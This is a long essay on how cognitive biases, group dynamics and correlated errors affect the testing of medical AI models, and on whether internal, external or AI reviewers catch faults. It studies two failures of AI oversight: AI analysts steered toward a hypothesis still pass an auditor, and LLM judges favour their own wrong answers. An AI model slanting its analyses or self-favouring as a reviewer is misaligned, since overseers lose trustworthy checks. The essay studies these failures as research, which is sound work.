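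Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer or number one has already seen. It can affect medical image labels because labellers often start from an existing report or a model's suggestion and correct it. If the first radiologist overlooked a small tumour, a second who starts from that report may overlook it too and label the image healthy. A later diagnosis can show that the patient had cancer, but someone must still judge whether the tumour was visible in the original image.

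Anchoring has replicated better than most findings in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring experiments across 36 samples of participants and found large effects. But the participants were estimating quantities such as the distance between two cities, and an experienced radiologist has much more to base a judgment on.

### Choosing a metric and splitting the data

A team can judge its mammogram model by the AUC, by sensitivity at a fixed specificity, or by the number of cancers the model finds that radiologists missed. The team can also keep or drop blurred images, and split the data by patient, hospital or year. Each choice may be reasonable, but together they can change the result substantially.

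Many-analyst studies measure how much analysts' choices matter by giving independent teams the same data and question. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known example in which 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes another, in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the scans the same way, and their choices affected their conclusions.

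Some of this disagreement comes from vague questions. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, had 73 teams examine whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, since the data contained six measures of support, on topics as different as pensions and housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that social scientists commonly start with a given hypothesis and some data that might suit it. Model developers are in much the same position, because "detect breast cancer" can mean several tasks and the developer usually decides which one.

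*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives the best recent estimate of how much results depend on the analyst. At least five analysts separately reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the new analyses gave the same result within a narrow margin, but 74% supported the original conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. So an analyst's choices seldom reverse an effect but often change its size, which matters where safety depends on the exact figure.

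*Researcher bias* (Shepperd, Bowes and Hall, 2014) combined 600 results from 42 studies of machine learning models that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. Most of the studies set out to compare algorithms, but the choice of algorithm explained 1.3% of the variation in performance, while the research group that did the work explained 31%.

Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues, in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"*, pointed out that research groups tend to reuse the same datasets and input measures, which makes it hard to separate a group's effect from the effect of its materials. When they looked only at results from the Eclipse family of datasets, the group's share fell to 3.6%, against 2.4% for the algorithm. Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017), in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, repeated the analysis on the larger NASA family and got 21.2% for the group and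 4.9% for the algorithm. They also concede that "research group" may stand for expertise or preferred methods. Results therefore depend on who does the work, but "researcher bias" is too strong a term for this dependence.

Teams can disagree without being biased. If their choices scatter at random, a single team's result is less certain than its stated margin of error suggests, but it isn't skewed in any particular direction. Economists call this extra uncertainty "nonstandard error", a concept that *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) credits to a study of 164 finance teams. Bias requires the choices to follow what the team hopes or expects to find, and there is much less evidence of that.

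Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported ideological bias among 71 teams analysing immigration data. Teams in favour of immigration tended to estimate more positive effects on support for social programmes than teams against it. The raw averages differed little, at 0.014 and −0.019, and the gap became large only after adjustments, mainly for the researchers' academic disciplines. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, replied that a coding error had in effect excluded four teams whose results contradicted this pattern, and that the effect was no longer significant once they corrected the error. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, 81 of the 84 models in their reanalysis showed no significant link. Borjas and Breznau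 (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. Because the estimated effect depends so heavily on the analyst's choices, it is weak evidence that ideology biases research findings.

Bertran and colleagues could test this more cleanly because their analysts were AI models. They ran nearly 5,000 analyses on three datasets, including the soccer referee data. Telling the models to look for support for a hypothesis had a large effect on their conclusions, while telling them it was plausible or implausible had a modest one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most aggressive instructions than under the sceptical ones.

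We can learn little about unconscious bias in people from a model that follows an instruction. But a separate AI auditor had checked each analysis for methodological errors, and the conclusions still shifted among the analyses that passed. A reviewer who asks only whether each choice was defensible could approve a result that the developer had steered. To notice this, the reviewer would need to see the analyses that the developer tried and dropped.

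A single outside reviewer also adds only one more set of choices. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), researchers used several AI analysts to find questionable choices in published papers, and 41 of the 55 affected findings were each flagged by only one analyst. Adding reviewers therefore uncovers more problems, but it also raises more false alarms. A medical expert examined five serious-looking cases from one analyst. In two, the original choice was probably better than the proposed alternative, and the other three only slightly qualified the papers' conclusions.

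### Looking for mistakes

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and trust evidence for what one already believes. It leads people testing a model to investigate disappointing results more closely than pleasing ones, so they miss bugs that raise the model's score while fixing those that lower it. Data leakage nearly always raises the score, which may be one reason Kapoor and Narayanan found so much of it.

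The same habit affects error analysis, in which developers study the cases their model got wrong. Suppose a team reviews 50 missed cancers, sees that many of the images are blurred, and blames image quality. To test that explanation, the team should also check what share of the cancers the model found were in blurred images. If the share is about the same, blur does not explain the misses. People who already have a satisfying explanation often skip this step.

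Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, measured confirmation bias in how people check code. Their subjects were applicants for research jobs at the World Bank, 805 of whom had shown that they could run a basic statistical regression. The applicants first read about six real trials in which similar teaching programmes had worked, so most expected a benefit. They then analysed data from an invented trial of such a programme in two states.

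The dataset used 99 to mark a missing test score, as its data dictionary explained. Treating the 99s as real scores made the programme appear to help pupils in one state by about 0.15 standard deviations and harm them in the other by about as much. With the 99s removed, it had almost no effect in either state. Ferman and Finamor randomly varied which state came first, so that the same mistake produced the result some applicants expected but surprised others.

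In the first state they analysed, 7.6% of applicants with the expected result found the mistake, compared with 8.6% of those with the surprising one. Chance could easily explain a gap that small (*p* ≈ 0.6), and this was the comparison the researchers had registered in advance. They later added a more precise estimate that also used the second state, which put the gap at 1.4 percentage points (*p* ≈ 0.05). Their headline claim that people are 20% more likely to detect errors behind surprising results is based on this later estimate.

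The evidence for confirmation bias here is therefore suggestive at best. But over 90% of the applicants never found the mistake while working through the two states, even though their two answers contradicted each other. Better coders found it more often but showed no sign of being less biased. Ordinary inattention may be the bigger danger for a developer, and a second reader could help with that whether or not anyone is biased.

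Observational studies suggest that biased judgements are common in everyday programming. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 students and professionals each work for an hour on their own projects with AI assistants. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions and judged 48.8% of them to be biased. The share was 56.4% for actions that involved the AI and, from the same counts, about 44% for the rest. One programmer, who had received a faulty suggestion from ChatGPT early on, dismissed its later correct answer as the same thing again.

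These percentages depend on what the researchers counted as bias, and they used 15 categories covering 90 kinds. The link with harm is also uncertain. In an earlier study of programming without AI, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that programmers later undid or discarded 80% of the actions labelled biased. When Zhou and colleagues applied that study's categories to their own sessions, programmers had undone 27% of the biased actions and 23% of the others, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Counting undone actions is an imperfect measure of harm, because programmers don't undo mistakes they never notice. The study by Zhou and colleagues also doesn't show that AI assistants cause bias, since people may turn to them for the parts of a job they understand least.

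### Deciding when to stop

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students gave more new money to a failing company division if they had originally chosen to fund it.

Zhou and colleagues group this habit with anchoring under the name "fixation". Fixation affected 76 of the 808 actions that involved AI. Programmers later undid 43% of those 76 actions, compared with 29% of all 808. One woman kept copying the same failing code and blamed the software environment for an error caused by a wrong file path. These programmers persisted for minutes, however, and a company may persist with a product for years.

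Escalation is also hard to recognise while it is happening. Machine learning projects often fail for a long time before they work, so a team that keeps going may be right. But every extra version the team tests gives it another chance of a lucky score.

Deadlines push people to stop checking too early. Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund found in 1983 that people under time pressure relied more on first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and numerical anchors. Time pressure also tends to affect testing most, because testing comes near the end of a project. If data preparation runs two months late and the launch date stays the same, the team will probably spend less time on external validation and error analysis.

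There is little direct evidence about deadlines in machine learning. The closest evidence in Zhou and colleagues' study concerns "instant gratification", their term for the bias of taking a quick solution despite its later drawbacks. It affected 19% of the programmers' actions involving AI, more than any other bias, though the hour-long recorded sessions may have encouraged haste.

### Setting the threshold and judging the result

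A developer must eventually decide whether its model is good enough, and at what threshold. The people who make that decision have usually spent months telling managers, investors and hospitals how good the model is. They may struggle to judge it fairly because of motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one wants, often without noticing.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) ran three experiments on how conflicts of interest bias judgment, described in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. In the first, 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms read five short cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Nine later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts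 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to an investor (*p* = 0.037).

Over five cases, that difference comes to 0.4 of an approval per auditor. The effect is modest, but the client was imaginary and nobody had to justify an answer. The auditors also had reason to be on guard. They had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", and had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Years of experience made no difference to their answers. These were outside auditors, so the result is also a reason not to assume that an outsider with a client is impartial.

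The auditors also said what they thought the correct figures were. Those working for the company gave figures somewhat more favourable to it, but Moore and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant. Their *p*-value of 0.081 does not match the test statistic printed beside it, which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.046.

Experiments 2 and 3 tested whether advocates could become impartial when it paid to do so. Each used 112 people, mostly in their twenties, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone in a group read the same information about a company. The buyer and seller announced what they thought it was worth, and their agents advised them. Each agent then privately gave the experimenters a valuation that was supposed to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of $14 million,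 the value chosen by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors.

The agents stayed partisan, and they badly underestimated how partisan they were.

| | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average private valuation, buyers' agents | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Average private valuation, sellers' agents | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Gap between the two sides | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |
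| Gap that agents thought their roles had caused | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |

In experiment 2, some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for further business from their client. The form of payment did not significantly affect the private valuations. Agents on a fixed fee favoured their clients even though they had nothing to gain by it. Anchoring could explain some of this, since the agents had seen their clients' valuations first, but the effect of the role remained when Moore and colleagues allowed for those valuations.

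In experiment 3, every agent received the same fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged only papers, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. Again, the private valuations did not differ significantly. The average bias was $1.4 million among agents who never met their clients and $3.5 million among the others, but with only 56 agents that difference could be chance (*p* = 0.11). The buyers and sellers also gave private valuations in this experiment and were paid for accuracy, but their roles still biased their valuations.

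Overconfidence, or too much certainty about one's own judgement, appeared in both experiments. Agents could double their bonus by betting that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. In experiment 3, 57% took the bet and only 25% were close enough to win it. Willingness to bet was only weakly related to accuracy.

It is reasonable to expect something similar from developers, who have far more at stake than a volunteer playing a role for an afternoon. But $3 is a weak incentive to be objective, and developers get better feedback than the agents did, because a test score on new data limits how far they can fool themselves. Motivated reasoning has the most influence on decisions that no score can settle, such as which labels to use or how many missed cancers to accept in return for fewer false alarms.

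Overconfidence can also lead a team to choose a threshold that leaves too little margin. If a model finds 90 of 100 cancers in the test data, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%, even on similar patients, but an overconfident team may treat the 90% as exact.

Developers can be biased in reviewing their own work without being dishonest. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that most professionals don't notice the gradual build-up of pressure to slant their conclusions, and that their assurances of objectivity deserve scepticism even when sincere. Penalties for lying would do little to correct a bias that developers are unaware of.

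### What happens in a group

A group usually makes the launch decision, and groups are poor at pooling what their members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 by asking groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups picked the strongest candidate. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the same information so that each member saw mostly the strengths of a weaker candidate. Those groups could still have identified the strongest candidate by combining their information, but fewer than a quarter did.

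Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a situation in which group members hold different facts that point to the right conclusion only when combined. This could easily happen in a mammogram project. The engineer who prepared the data knows that most of the cancer images came from one hospital, and the radiologist knows that this hospital's scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they suggest that the model may be recognising the mark rather than the cancer. At the launch meeting, people are likely to discuss what they all already know, such as the test score.

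This effect is large and has held up well. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, by Li Lu and colleagues, found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. The groups were mostly strangers who met briefly in a laboratory, whereas colleagues can write things down and meet again. But the experimenters made sure that someone in the group knew each relevant fact, and in a real project the person who knows about the scanner may not be at the meeting.

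People also hold back facts that they know are important. In 1970 Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described the "MUM effect", a reluctance to pass on bad news even when the messenger is not to blame for it. In a company, information often has to pass through several layers of management. If, to use invented numbers, each of three people has an 80% chance of passing on a worrying test result, it reaches the top only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Senior managers can therefore honestly believe that a product has no serious problems when several of their staff know otherwise.

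Groupthink is the best-known group bias, but the evidence for it is among the weakest. In 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis proposed that members of close-knit groups under pressure suppress their doubts for the sake of unity. He based the idea on case studies of American foreign policy failures, including the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Failures alone can't show whether equally close-knit groups often decide well. In later laboratory studies, close-knit groups did not reliably make worse decisions, and the symptoms Janis described seldom appeared together.

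Conformity is a narrower finding than groupthink and has done much better in replications. In the 1950s Solomon Asch showed that some people will go along with a majority that is plainly wrong about the length of a line. Brundage and colleagues mention groupthink in their case for outside audits, but that case would be stronger if it relied on conformity, unshared information and reluctance to pass on bad news.

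Normalisation of deviance develops over a longer period. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the Space Shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The design did not allow for damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but hot gas had damaged them on earlier flights. Each time, the Shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers came to accept a little more damage as normal. Then a seal failed on an unusually cold morning. Vaughan concluded that the people involved had mostly followed the rules, and that the gradual change in what they considered acceptable did more harm than any misconduct.

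Something similar could happen with a model that keeps missing tumours in dense breast tissue. The first time, the team investigates. By the fifth version, the problem is on a list of known limitations, and nobody asks whether it should stop the launch. Vaughan's evidence comes mainly from a detailed study of one disaster, so it can't show how often organisations tolerate such anomalies without harm. But the mechanism suggests that someone reading the list for the first time might catch the problem, because they haven't had years to get used to it. That person could come from another company or another department.

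## Can an independent team inside the company do the job?

A reviewer from another department has not had years to get used to a model's faults, and can also do several things that an outsider usually cannot. An employee can open the training data, for instance, while an outside auditor often sees only the model's outputs. An outsider checking the skin lesion model without the photographs would have had to guess that ink mattered before testing for it, but anyone scrolling through the training set could have seen the ink. (A few AI companies now give outside evaluators access of this kind.)

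Employees can also step in early. Epic defined sepsis before it trained its model. A staff doctor who objected at that stage to using billing codes in the definition might have delayed the project by a few weeks, whereas hundreds of hospitals were using the model by the time the Michigan researchers published their results. Insiders also know who prepared which data, so they can trace a fault to its cause, and they can check every new version without negotiating a contract.

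In their 2020 paper on internal audits, Raji and colleagues write that such audits have controlled risk effectively in finance, aviation, chemicals, food and pharmaceuticals. But companies in those industries also face outside checks, so their record can't show how well internal auditing would work alone.

### What an internal audit involves

Raji and colleagues propose an internal audit in five stages. They illustrate it with two invented products, a tool that screens reports of child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile.

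1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm, mostly without touching the model. They bring in independent experts and people from the groups affected, because developers may not be aware of their own assumptions.

2. Mapping. The auditors find out who built each part, interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis. This is a standard engineering exercise in which people list the ways a product could fail and what would follow from each. If the abuse tool misses a case, a child may die, and if it raises a false alarm, a family may be split up.

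3. Collecting documents. The auditors gather records of the data and the model, and can make the developers write any that are missing. For the photo booth, these records show that about 78% of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger.

4. Testing. The auditors try to make the model fail in the ways they have listed, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.

5. Reflection. The auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers. For something like the abuse tool, they may recommend cancelling the project.

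The first two stages are the most valuable for finding faults that ordinary testing misses, because people question the task during them, before anyone looks at a score. However, the paper has no data on how many faults such an audit finds. The auditors also measure the product against principles the company chose for itself, and the paper does not define an acceptable level of performance. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management.

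### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have long separated the people who build models from the people who check them. They use these models to decide who gets a loan and how much money they must hold against losses. The current American rules are in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in April to replace their 2011 guidance.

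The guidance's central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to make people act on what they find. The guidance gives more weight to how rigorous the review is than to how the bank organises its departments, so a separate validation department would not be enough if everyone ignored its objections.

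Validators normally examine a model before its first use. They assess its design, assumptions and data, and compare its outputs with what happened. The bank then keeps monitoring the model in case conditions change. If the bank's internal audit department is involved, it generally checks whether the whole process is rigorous rather than repeating the validation. Under the guidance, banks should also consider risks across models, since several may depend on the same data or assumptions and go wrong together.

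This guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, so other industries could not simply copy it as a strict regime. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to request information about such models.

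### Red teams, sealed tests and blind analysis

A red team is a group whose job is to make a system fail. Ordinary testing runs the model on a sample of typical cases, while a red team picks inputs that seem likely to break the model. The team can therefore find rare but severe failures that a sample would probably not contain. Red teaming also works against confirmation bias, because the team's members succeed by finding problems. But a red team can't estimate how often a failure will happen in practice, and its members can only try the attacks they think of.

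A sealed test set is a simple defence against reusing test data. Someone outside the development team keeps the data and runs the finished model on it once. In the earlier example of twenty models tested on 100 cancers, the best model appeared to find nearly 96% of them when its true sensitivity was 90%. This inflation would disappear if the team had to pick one model first and submit only that one for the sealed test. The result would still be wrong if the sealed data had the wrong labels, though.

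Blind analysis hides the result while people decide how to calculate it. Particle physicists often do this, for example by adding a secret number to their measurements and subtracting it only after they have made every other choice. A mammogram team could ask a colleague to hide the scores until it had decided which blurred images to exclude and had finished looking for bugs. The team would then have no reason to look harder for mistakes if the score was low than if it was high.

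A team can also write down the metric, the threshold, the exclusions and the pass mark before it sees any results. Evidence from medicine suggests that this matters. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 had found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. Other things changed over those years, including ordinary treatment for heart disease, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

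All of these methods can work inside a company, and a developer that used them would avoid many of the problems described in the previous two sections. But each method needs someone with the authority to say no. The person holding the sealed test set may open it early if they report to the manager who promised the launch date.

### How shared blind spots add up

Suppose a developer misses 10% of a product's serious faults, and a second reviewer also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, the reviewer will miss a tenth of the faults the developer missed, so 1% of the faults will get past both. But if the reviewer has similar training and works from the same documents, the reviewer might miss half of what the developer missed. Then 5% will get past both, even though the reviewer still misses only 10% of all the faults.

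The table compares four possible reviewers for the same developer.

| Second reviewer | Share of all faults it misses | Share of the developer's missed faults it also misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and independent | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Less skilled but independent | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| Skilled, with similar blind spots | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Skilled, with identical blind spots | 10% | 100% | 10% |

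The less skilled outsider in the second row is more useful than the expert colleague in the third. An independent reviewer could miss half of all faults and still do as well as that colleague. This is a good argument for outsiders, but only those with different blind spots.

Adding more colleagues doesn't help much either. If reviewers missed faults independently, a third would reduce the share of faults that everyone misses from 1% to 0.1%. But suppose the overlap arises because nobody with that training can see certain faults, while each reviewer misses the others independently. The figures in the third row would then imply that about 4.7% of all faults are invisible to these reviewers. A third colleague would reduce the shared misses only from 5% to 4.7%, and adding more colleagues with the same training would not reduce them further.

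### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate teams write the same program. In "N-version programming", a computer runs several versions side by side and uses the majority answer. This should be extremely reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

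Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

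Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. The figures in the paper imply that this would have happened only about 126 times if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. In one case, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. In another case, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. Shared faults appeared at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them. Knight and Leveson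 suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment is limited as evidence about review because the programs were short, most of the students had little work experience, and people reading someone else's code may notice different things from people writing their own. The second versions were also useful. In more than nine in ten of the tests on which any program failed, only one did, so comparing its output with another program's would have exposed the failure.

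For life-critical systems, however, the rare joint failures are the ones that matter. Raji and colleagues give the usual limit for critical aircraft systems as one failure in a billion hours of use, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at this level. A company cannot test the assumption that its second team will catch everything the first one missed.

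### The Boeing 737 MAX

Some of Boeing's internal reviewers saw the danger in its 737 MAX airliner, so shared blind spots were not the main problem there. The 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two flights. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on just one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On both flights a false reading set it off repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

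The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, but it delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. Some Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, check on the FAA's behalf that designs meet its rules. They are meant to represent the FAA's interests even though they work for Boeing.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot considered the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees serving as authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

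In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about false sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, which together later brought down both aircraft. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

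These employees were under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The representatives had the expertise required by the banks' standard of effective challenge, but too little independence and standing to meet it.

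The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is often angry. Important warnings are also easier to pick out after a crash than among the hundreds of concerns that engineers raise on any new aircraft. But the report quotes Boeing's own records at length, and it concedes that some of the failures to report information broke no rule. For example, Boeing had no duty to tell the FAA about the ten-second test.

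The case is weaker evidence for outside review than it may seem, because the FAA, the outside reviewer, failed too. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speeds. Hours later, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee also describes FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own technical experts. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2020, 43% of those who replied thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed safety concerns would not be addressed.

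Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and their managers may not interfere with employees who do delegated work. The FAA approves those employees and assigns them advisers they can talk to directly. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and activates only once for each event, and the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

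Congress let delegation continue, and some of the pressure remains. An expert panel created by the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit to make interference and retaliation harder, but that there were still opportunities for retaliation, particularly through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first.

An internal team that avoided all these problems could make a product safer, but outsiders would still have little reason to believe its findings. Brundage and colleagues point out that people who see only what a company chooses to publish can't tell whether it softened or withheld bad results. A hospital considering a cancer model would struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one, because both could send it a favourable internal report.

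### AI models as reviewers

Developers now often use one AI model to check the work of another. Models grade answers, filter training data and monitor products already in use for bad behaviour. An AI reviewer costs far less than a human expert, can read every line of a large program, and has no career to protect. But much of its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the model it is checking.

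Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives the study's figure as 60% on some tests. On questions with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may grow as models improve.

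Kohli worked out what this overlap does to a panel of reviewers. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For *k* reviewers with an average correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent reviewers:

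*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/*ρ*, so even an unlimited supply of similar models would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Kohli estimates that independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about one time in eleven. On three sets of questions, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on Kohli's measure of independence, while the models scored between 2.2 and 2.5. That comparison favours the annotators, because their own majority determined which answers counted as correct. The models also date from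 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes on such questions.

Models may also prefer their own work. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared how models and people judged chatbot answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own about 25 points more, but GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. The researchers had too little data to be sure this was favouritism, and all three models are now very old. In 2025, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that on tasks with checkable answers, strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when their own answers were wrong, strong models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them anyway. This last finding is the most worrying for a developer that uses the same model to write and review code.

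One possible remedy is to use a reviewer from a different developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested a version of this with 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from five families. The researchers had pairs of models judge whether the same statements were true and counted how often both accepted a false one. They used the models' written answers and also probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

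With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The explanation is in the general form of the blind-spot arithmetic. If two reviewers miss faults at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

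*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false statements. Reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family is slightly worse and accepts 25%, the share rises to 9.5%. Using a model from another family therefore restores a little independence, but a developer can easily lose the benefit by choosing a less accurate one. Across all the pairs, the share that both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

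Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that works when nobody knows the right answers. They give each model a statement and its opposite, for instance that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models both do this, they have made the same mistake. The check can't catch two models that confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. For the same reason, it can't catch the errors of reviewers who consistently apply the same wrong specification, whether they are models or people.

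A developer can get more from an AI reviewer by having it collect evidence that doesn't depend on its opinion. For instance, it could write and run a program that searches for patients who appear in both the training and test sets. Anyone can check the matches, including people who don't trust the reviewer.

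## What have outside evaluations of cancer-screening AI found?

Breast screening is a good place to check whether outside evaluators find faults that developers miss. Several companies sell software that reads mammograms, and screening programmes hold years of images from women whose later diagnoses are known. Researchers can run a product on those images without putting anyone at risk.

Developers sometimes help to test their own software on outside data. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, reported an external validation of software from the British company Kheiron Medical Technologies on 275,900 mammograms, and Kheiron employees were among the authors. It therefore matters who did the analysis and who paid for it, as well as where the images came from.

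### How clinics read mammograms

A screening mammogram normally consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. The British programme invites women aged about 50 to 70 every three years, and two trained readers examine each woman's images. If they disagree about calling her back, a third reader or a panel decides, a step called arbitration. Most European programmes also use two readers, while in the United States a single radiologist usually reads the images.

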